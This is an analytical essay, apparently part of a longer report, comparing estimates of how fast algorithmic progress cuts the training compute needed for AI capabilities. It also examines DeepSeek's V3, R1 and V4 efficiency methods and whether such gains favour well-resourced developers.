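In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues replaced error on text with the capability score that became the ECI. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so that only compute could explain the differences within a family. They then used k to calculate b for other models and measured how fast b rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

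Only three families had enough published data, all of them from Meta's Llama series. Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. But the three families disagree:

| Family that supplies the slope | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
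| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A small k means that extra compute doesn't help much, so better methods must have caused more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. They give an overall range of 1 to 50 times a year. The central figure depends on the slope of just 12 models, four per family, all from one company.

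Other analyses of the same data give rates above and below 6. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7, but that figure is biased downwards because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better methods. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9.

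An appendix compares models of similar capability, looking for later ones that took less compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 10 times a year, but the rate for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 400 times. Such comparisons can be badly misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed for Grok 4.

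### The cheapest model at each score

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher mainly used direct comparison. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time, for models dating from March 2023 to September 2025.

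For a score of 20, for example, he started with GPT-4, the first model in his data to reach it. He then kept only the later models that reached 20 with less compute than any earlier model that had done so. He plotted the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and drew the best-fitting line. Its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

| Score reached | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line |
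|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 times | 7 |
| 10 | 70 times | 3 |
| 15 | 11 times | 6 |
| 20 | 9 times | 8 |
| 25 | 210 times | 7 |
| 30 | 17 times | 5 |
| 35 | 26 times | 5 |
| 40 | 16 times | 6 |
| 45 | 30,000 times | 6 |
| 50 | 2 times | 2 |
| 55 | 11 times | 2 |
| 60 | 6 times | 2 |

The median is a 16-fold fall per year. Scher also averaged the logarithms, giving more weight to the levels he trusted and none to the top three. This gives a 57-fold fall per year, which the title rounds to "60×". Much of the difference comes from the absurd result at 45 points, without which the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

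As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and performed better with an eleventh of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell about 47-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It wrote around 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that this raised the cost of running the test about 11-fold, from $3.40 to $38. Some of the gain did not come from reasoning, though, since the two models did about equally well on another set of tests before any training to reason, despite the gap in training compute.

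### Objections to the sixtyfold figure

In an online exchange with Scher, one critic argued that the slopes were too unstable to support any conclusion. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 19,400 a year, depending on the score. With the least reliable estimates included, the factor for one score was 2.65 × 10^16.

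The critic also argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times, while the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim, but noted that Grok 3 alone had probably caused the whole drop in the average, and preferred the median for that reason. The critic also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

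Scher's tests show that some of the lines depend heavily on single models. At 10 points, leaving out one model can change the rate from 70 times a year to 1.2 times or to 10 million times. At 15 points, the rate stays between 8 and 13 times a year whichever model he leaves out. Some data is also missing, because OpenAI and others don't publish their training compute. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and may well have used less compute, and a lower starting point would make that line less steep.

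Newer models may also have seen the test questions during training, or their developers may have tuned them to the tests. Either would raise their scores and make a given capability seem to need less compute than it does. A check in the *Rosetta Stone* paper suggests that tuning has a modest effect. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capability separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of frontier progress, and the difference could be due to chance. However, the check doesn't show whether developers of models trained with little compute tune more than others.

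Reasoning models are harder to account for because part of their score comes from using more compute on each answer. Scher counts this as genuine progress. He is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, where it matters most whether a model can do something at all, and he cites a study in which an AI-written software exploit cost only about $24. The critic replied that running costs do matter for ordinary economic work. The critic is surely right about developers with few chips and many customers, since a model that takes little compute to train but needs ten times as many tokens per answer only moves the shortage from training to inference.

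Prices have also fallen quickly. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell by a factor of 37 a year at the median level. But according to a study he cites, the price of completing a benchmark at a given level fell by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year, because newer models use more tokens. He took this as a small reason to lower his estimate. Overall, he estimates catch-up progress at a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

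### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and the critic both forecast how far the compute needed for a given score would fall in a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train a model with a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth as much, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. On a thousand H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed, DeepSeek's training run would take about five months, and the one the critic predicted would take 12 days.

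The date has passed, but nobody can judge the forecasts from the current index, because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points in August 2026, fewer than the much weaker DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored a year earlier. By late November, the highest score of any model was 65 points. A model trained with little compute would now have to match the best in the world to reach that score, which neither forecaster meant. To settle the question, someone would have to run the ten tests from 2025 on small models from 2026 whose training compute is known.

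The two forecasts were close. The critic's interval corresponds to the compute needed falling by a factor of 4 to 63 a year, so even the critic, who doubted the method, thought a factor of 3 unlikely on this measure. But the critic added that the measure would tend to overstate catch-up progress, for the reasons already given.

### Shared progress and company secrets

None of these estimates separates the methods that everyone has from those that a single company keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do so with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, none of them reasoning models. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converted each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers after correcting for guesses. They then split this into parts:

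log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, so it measures shared progress. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. The period term rose by 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

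That gain averages about 3.5 times a year over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods, which is close to the estimate for 2012 to 2023. But it had already reached its full size in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and the regression shows no further shared progress after that. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the total gain was only 2.2 times, too small to distinguish from no gain.

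Differences between developers were much larger. Small developers would have needed 61 times as much compute to match what Microsoft achieved with its own. This may be partly because of Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained largely on text written by other models. DeepSeek's factor is 2.3. By the same formula, the factor is 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI, though the two American figures are very uncertain. The study therefore provides no evidence that Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones. Luck and specialisation matter a lot even within a company, where a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

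The largest falls in compute occur at modest levels of capability. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model able to score 15 percent on a scale where zero is pure guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years, or by a factor of 7 a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or by a factor of almost 90 a year, but they mention this figure only as an unreported result and don't say which models it depends on. Epoch AI also points out that compute figures for small models usually leave out the compute used for the larger models they learned from.

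At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. The score rose from 30 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to 85 percent for GPT-4.5, the best of their last, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They calculate that compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. Together these exceed the actual increase, and a model-specific term of −1.3 accounts for the difference. This means GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute would predict.

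GPT-4.5 may look inefficient only because its compute was overestimated. The figure of 4 × 10^27 FLOP comes from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai and is several times what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4. If it is too high, the calculation also exaggerates the role of compute. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any estimates from that website, DeepSeek V3 became the best model, and compute still made the largest contribution, at 1.5. But they put V3's training compute at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 20 times the usual estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, apparently because they counted all its parameters, although it uses only a fraction of them for each token. With the usual estimate and the same slope, compute would contribute 0.5 and shared progress 0.7.

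Correcting the data would change the slope too, so that calculation is only a rough guide. Other evidence also suggests that compute matters a lot at the frontier. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and more data. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, better methods alone would raise frontier capability by 0.3 of the total 0.55 units a year, which leaves a little under half for compute. Saying that compute accounts for about half or more of frontier progress is therefore easier to defend than saying it accounts for 80 to 90 percent.

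### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each estimate includes. The threefold rate covers only pre-training. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models brought a further gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If pre-training became 3 times as efficient each year and reasoning added a one-off tenfold gain spread over two years, the total would be 3 × √10, or about 9.5 times a year. That is close to several of the newer estimates, even with pre-training efficiency improving no faster than before.

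The choice of models also affects the estimate. The statistical fit for 2012 to 2023 describes the average model of each year, while MIRI's lines pass only through models that set a record for low compute. Those lines also start with the first model to reach a given level, which often used more compute than it needed because its developer was trying something new. Later models can also learn from the outputs of earlier ones.

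The rate also differs by capability level, but the pattern is less clear than it appears from the 8,000-fold figure. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the compute needed to match Claude 2, a model from 2023, fell by 300 to 400 times a year, while the compute needed to match o1 fell by only 2 times. The compute needed for Scher's top three levels fell by 2 to 11 times, which also looks slower than for most of the others. However, the fall was 10 times a year for a capability band that overlaps with Claude 2's and reaches only slightly higher, so much of the variation is noise. The highest levels had also existed for only a few months, which left little time for other models to match them with less compute.

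Ho's own best guess for all of training is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. One of his reasons for caution is that this rate would make DeepSeek V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better data and innovations that work best at large scale explain much of the gain. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train and scores much higher on MMLU. He estimates a fall of 2 to 5 times a year from that pair alone.

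### From yearly rates to months of lag

The lag formula should use the speed of catch-up for capabilities that the leader reached only recently. We can infer almost nothing about that speed from an 8,000-fold fall in the compute needed to match a weak model from 2023.

The next table applies the estimates to a tenfold gap in training compute. The column for a fixed capability assumes the follower's compute doesn't grow. The last column assumes both sides increase their compute fivefold a year.

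| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Months to reach a fixed capability | Lag behind a moving leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 28 (15 to 48) | 11 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5 times | 22 | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | 6 times (1 to 50) | 15 (7 to never) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 12 (7 to 40) | 7 months |
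| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 times | 7 | 5 months |

The rates differ by a factor of about 20, but the lag only roughly doubles from the bottom row to the top, partly because growth in physical compute helps close the gap in every row. The choice of estimate matters much more for how soon a developer with a fixed budget can reach a dangerous capability. For a hundredfold gap, all the times double.

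A second calculation uses the *Rosetta Stone* slope and doesn't need a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. With a slope of k = 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 points on the ECI. The best score rises by 14 points a year, so a follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should trail by about eight months. The Llama 3.1 slope gives a little under six months and the Llama 2 slope a little over nine. These slopes come from non-reasoning models, and nobody knows how well they hold for the models of 2026.

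The observed lag of six and a half months falls within that range, so if the gap in training compute is tenfold, Chinese developers may need no special advantage to stay as close as they are. With a 16-fold gap, the same calculation gives a lag of 7 to 11 months, so they would probably need some help that the leaders don't get.

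## How DeepSeek came close to the frontier with less compute

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, did about as well as the best open-weight model of the time with roughly a tenth of the training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek followed it with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, and many people concluded that clever methods could replace chips. DeepSeek's methods were very good, but the company published them for anyone to copy, and its next large model, V4, still trailed the American leaders by months.

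### V3's training run

According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula C = 6ND should therefore count only those 37 billion:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Training compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
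| DeepSeek R1, including V3 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| OpenAI's o1 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI's speculative estimate) |

Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3, uses all its parameters for every token and took 11.5 times as much compute to train as V3. In DeepSeek's comparison of the two models before post-training, V3 scored 87.1 percent on MMLU to Llama's 84.4, and 61.6 percent on competition mathematics to Llama's 49. But Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which is what scaling laws measure. Some of V3's lead in mathematics and programming probably comes from DeepSeek having increased the share of both in its training data.

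### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Of that, $5.328 million is for pre-training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for post-training.

The hours are plausible. They imply that each H800 did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during pre-training, a third of the 16-bit peak of an H100, which is essentially the same chip with faster links to other chips. Outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on, as Dario Amodei points out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

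DeepSeek says the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It is a rental price for chips, so it doesn't cover salaries either. It also can't include much of the cost of the internal R1 model that generated some of V3's post-training data, since it counts only $10,000 for post-training, or 5,000 chip-hours.

Amodei cites a report, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If all 50,000 had been H800s and had worked together perfectly, they could have completed V3's training run in 56 hours. DeepSeek actually used 2,048 chips for just under two months. The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of one successful run, and DeepSeek could apparently afford many.

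Amodei guesses that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If so, DeepSeek's disadvantage in total compute was far less than tenfold, even though its final training runs were about a tenth the size of its competitors'. However, DeepSeek's reported chip total includes H20s, which are much less useful for training.

### Where the savings came from

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward part with a mixture of experts, which consists of 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the best eight and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

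A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need 18 times as much compute as V3, but it would probably also be better, so the real saving is smaller. The design reduces compute in both training and inference, but it doesn't save memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek admits that the recommended set-up for running V3 is large enough to burden small teams.

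A mixture-of-experts model wastes chips if it sends most tokens to a few experts. Developers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead raises or lowers each expert's score by a small amount that affects only whether the model picks that expert, and adjusts the amount after every training step according to how many tokens the expert received. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with this method raised the score on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5 percent and on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

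The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. On V3's cluster, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could be sent to and scheduled the work so that chips could send one batch of data while processing another. Fully overlapping communication with computation would almost double the speed of training without changing the number of operations. This is the part of the design most plausibly shaped by the H800's slow links, a result of export controls.

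Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model runs. To write each new token, a model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Standard attention with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them into 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and adds 64 more to track the token's position. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes across all layers instead of more than 500. But many developers already used a form of attention that shares keys and values within groups of attention heads and typically stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores about 3.6 times fewer numbers than this form, compared with 57 times fewer than standard attention.

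For most of its calculations, DeepSeek stored each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range, so one unusually large number can spoil the precision of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, regularly added up partial results at higher precision, and kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at 16 bits or more.

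DeepSeek tested this on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, V3 would need roughly a quarter more compute to make up for a 0.25 percent increase in loss, which is well below the possible doubling in speed. However, V3's chips ran at a third of their 16-bit peak, which is also a plausible speed for ordinary 16-bit training, so other delays may have offset much of the gain.

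Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one, so that it could learn more from the same text. This takes slightly more compute per token. In a test on another model with 229 billion parameters, two-token prediction raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 percent and the school mathematics score from 72.3 to 74, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. The finished model can also use the second prediction to write faster. It checks the predicted token before accepting it, and because 85 to 90 percent of these predictions are right, it writes 1.8 times as fast.

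| Method | Training | Memory | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far fewer operations per token | No saving | Far fewer operations per token |
| Latent attention | Little change | Much smaller store of keys and values | Longer texts and more users per chip |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Same operations, up to twice as fast | Less per number | Also faster |
| Predicting two tokens | Slightly more operations, better scores on most tests | Slightly more in training | Up to 1.8 times as fast |

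Only the mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of operations, so it must account for much of the gap between V3 and Llama, along with better data. The other methods mostly use each chip more efficiently or reduce the resources needed to run the finished model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning. The usual approach needs a second model, called a critic and often as large as the first, to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the average for the group:

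advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 each while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Training also limits how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from a reference model.

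GRPO saves the memory and compute that a critic would use, but the model still has to generate all eight answers. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from it, which is one reason R1 depended so much on V3.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, everything after V3 took only about a fifth as much compute as V3. Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 for this reason. In his view, reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He expected this to end as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on reasoning training.

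### Ahead of the trend or on it?

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes how the low cost of V3 challenged assumptions about what it takes to build a leading model. Fortune (2026) argues that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to become more efficient, and quotes Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who says that researchers with limited compute "also come up with extremely smart algorithms". Huang has an interest in this view, because it suggests that restricting sales of Nvidia's chips to China doesn't work.

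Amodei argues that V3 was what the existing trend predicted. He guesses that costs fall fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, a gap he puts at about a factor of two in cost, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. He says that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 to $40 million, V3 was about four to seven times cheaper, which is on the trend at best.

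This argument depends heavily on the factor of two, which is also a guess. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the predicted saving would be only three to four times, and DeepSeek would have been slightly ahead of the trend. V3 looks far more exceptional when compared with Llama, since an 11.5-fold saving in five months equals about 350-fold a year. But Llama 3.1 405B probably used much more compute than it needed. Epoch AI makes the same comparison and still considers V3 an example of the usual trend.

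Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind the American models, close to the lag that later evaluations found. He also denied that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought the company had plenty of chips. He has an interest too, since he wrote the essay to defend those controls. Scarcity seems to partly explain the work on communication between chips, but a mixture of experts and latent attention are useful on any hardware.

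DeepSeek published V3 and its methods, and Amodei expected American companies to use any savings that were new to them to train better models rather than to cut their budgets.

### Why efficiency may raise spending on compute

Nvidia's investors apparently feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that these companies would buy more. Better methods make large training runs more attractive because each one produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so people use more of it. If a new method halves the cost of a task and customers then want three times as many tasks, spending rises by half, but if they want only 50 percent more, spending falls by a quarter.

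Which of these happens depends on demand. Spending on computers grew to about 1 percent of American GDP by 2000 as computing became cheaper, but then stalled, perhaps because most people had the computers they wanted. Epoch AI expects spending on AI to keep growing for longer if AI becomes able to do a large share of human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, so hardware spending would have room to grow a hundredfold.

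Spending on AI compute has so far risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly, which supports Epoch AI's view. Better algorithms may not have caused the increase, and investors might have spent just as much because larger models kept getting better. But the increase suggests that leaders won't cut their budgets in response to an efficiency gain, as they would have to for the gain to help a follower narrow the compute gap.

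### V4 and the shortage of compute

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula as before, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

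The threefold increase in compute from V3 to V4-Pro over 16 months was slow. At the usual fivefold yearly growth, V4-Pro would have used more than eight times as much compute as V3. Even so, the US government's tests put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4-Pro used about a seventh of the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Reaching the same level eight months later with that much less compute corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 18-fold a year. The true figure is probably lower, because V4-Pro's total here leaves out post-training.

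V4-Flash shows that DeepSeek also cares about the cost of running its models. Before post-training, it beats the previous model, V3.2, on most of DeepSeek's tests, though not on some mathematics and programming ones. It uses only about a third as many parameters per token as V3.2, which makes it cheaper to run, but its training compute was perhaps only a third lower. DeepSeek trained it on almost 2,500 tokens per active parameter, far more than the 20 that make the best use of a training budget under the Chinchilla law.

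V4's attention is designed for very long texts. Some layers compress every four tokens into one entry and attend only to the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. Other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much compute per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for keys and values. On short texts this advantage largely disappears, and V4-Pro needs more compute per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

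DeepSeek also trained V4 with Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had credited with doubling what his team got out of each token, so at least one rival shared Moonshot's advantage.

It isn't clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, but DeepSeek didn't say whether it also used Nvidia's. Quartz (2026) also describes the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips alone, which goes further than Huawei's own claim. There is better evidence about which chips can run the finished model. DeepSeek tested its inference software on both companies' chips, and SemiAnalysis describes V4 as partly designed for inference on Huawei's.

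Based on reasoning tests, DeepSeek puts V4-Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models, while the US government's evaluation puts the gap at eight months. DeepSeek compared V4 with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week. V4-Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini in competitive programming but well behind Gemini on factual questions, scoring 57.9 percent to Gemini's 75.6 percent.

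V4-Pro's best results also take a lot of inference compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scores 7.7 percent when it answers directly and 37.7 percent when it reasons at maximum length. DeepSeek didn't have enough chips to offer this much compute cheaply. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". V4-Pro uses less than four times as many parameters per token, so much of the price difference probably reflects the chip shortage. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived.

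## Whether efficiency gains favour developers with more compute

Better algorithms could favour developers with more compute in two ways. Some methods save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one, so these developers gain more from them even if everyone knows about them. They can also run more experiments and so may discover more methods. Both effects seem real but moderate while people do most of the research. They could become much stronger if AI systems take over that work.

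### Gains that grow with scale

Suppose that the reducible error falls as C^−0.15 under an old training method and as C^−0.18 under a new one, where C is the training compute, and that the two methods do equally well at 10^19 FLOP. To match an old-method run of C FLOP, the new method then needs less compute by a factor of

gain = (C / 10^19)^(1 − 0.15/0.18) = (C / 10^19)^(1/6)

The gain rises from 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP to 10 at 10^25 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the new method needs about 1.5 times as much compute as the old one. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

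In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each modern choice saved.

| Modern choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 times |
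| Rotary position encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44 times |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 times |

The combined gain is even smaller than these modest individual results imply. Multiplying the results for four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold saving in compute, but a Transformer without the four changes needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with all of them. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for, so testing components one at a time would exaggerate the value of the newer ones.

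They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, which many language models used before Transformers appeared in 2017. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The reducible error fell with compute as C^−0.067 for LSTMs, C^−0.089 for a Transformer with older components and C^−0.093 for modern Transformers. The two Transformer exponents are close, so the improvements since 2017 help about equally at every scale. But the advantage over LSTMs grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. The fitted curves imply an advantage of about 90 times at 10^20 FLOP and 2,300 times at 10^25 FLOP.

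The other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla team later found that model size and data should grow about equally. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 46 at 10^25 FLOP.

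At about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better split 3.7, and everything else 2.6, including an estimate of 2 for mixture of experts taken from other papers. The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20 times.

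### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments stop at roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extrapolating to about 100,000 times more compute. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total changes from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still fit the results at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs far less thoroughly than Transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow that difference between the exponents.

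DeepMind's Gopher offers a check on the other large gain. The formula gives a saving of about 14-fold at Gopher's budget. But with the same rounded constants, matching Gopher's actual loss with a better split would have given only about a fourfold saving in compute. (The unrounded constants and the 2024 re-fit make it two- to threefold.) The saving is smaller because Gopher didn't closely follow the 2020 advice, which implies a model of about 800 billion parameters, while Gopher had 280 billion. Real developers may therefore have gained much less from the correction than the reconstruction assumes.

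There is also evidence of large gains at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain this. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, may explain part of it. Their study also ends in 2023.

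Some of their classifications may also be wrong. They treat mixture of experts as equally useful at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. The compute saving is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Filtering training data may become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps developers with little compute, but that those with enough compute do best without it. Nobody has published a comparable curve for reinforcement learning.

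Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make a similar distinction. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at high compute. They estimated gains from published results, then tested some of the innovations by training two small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

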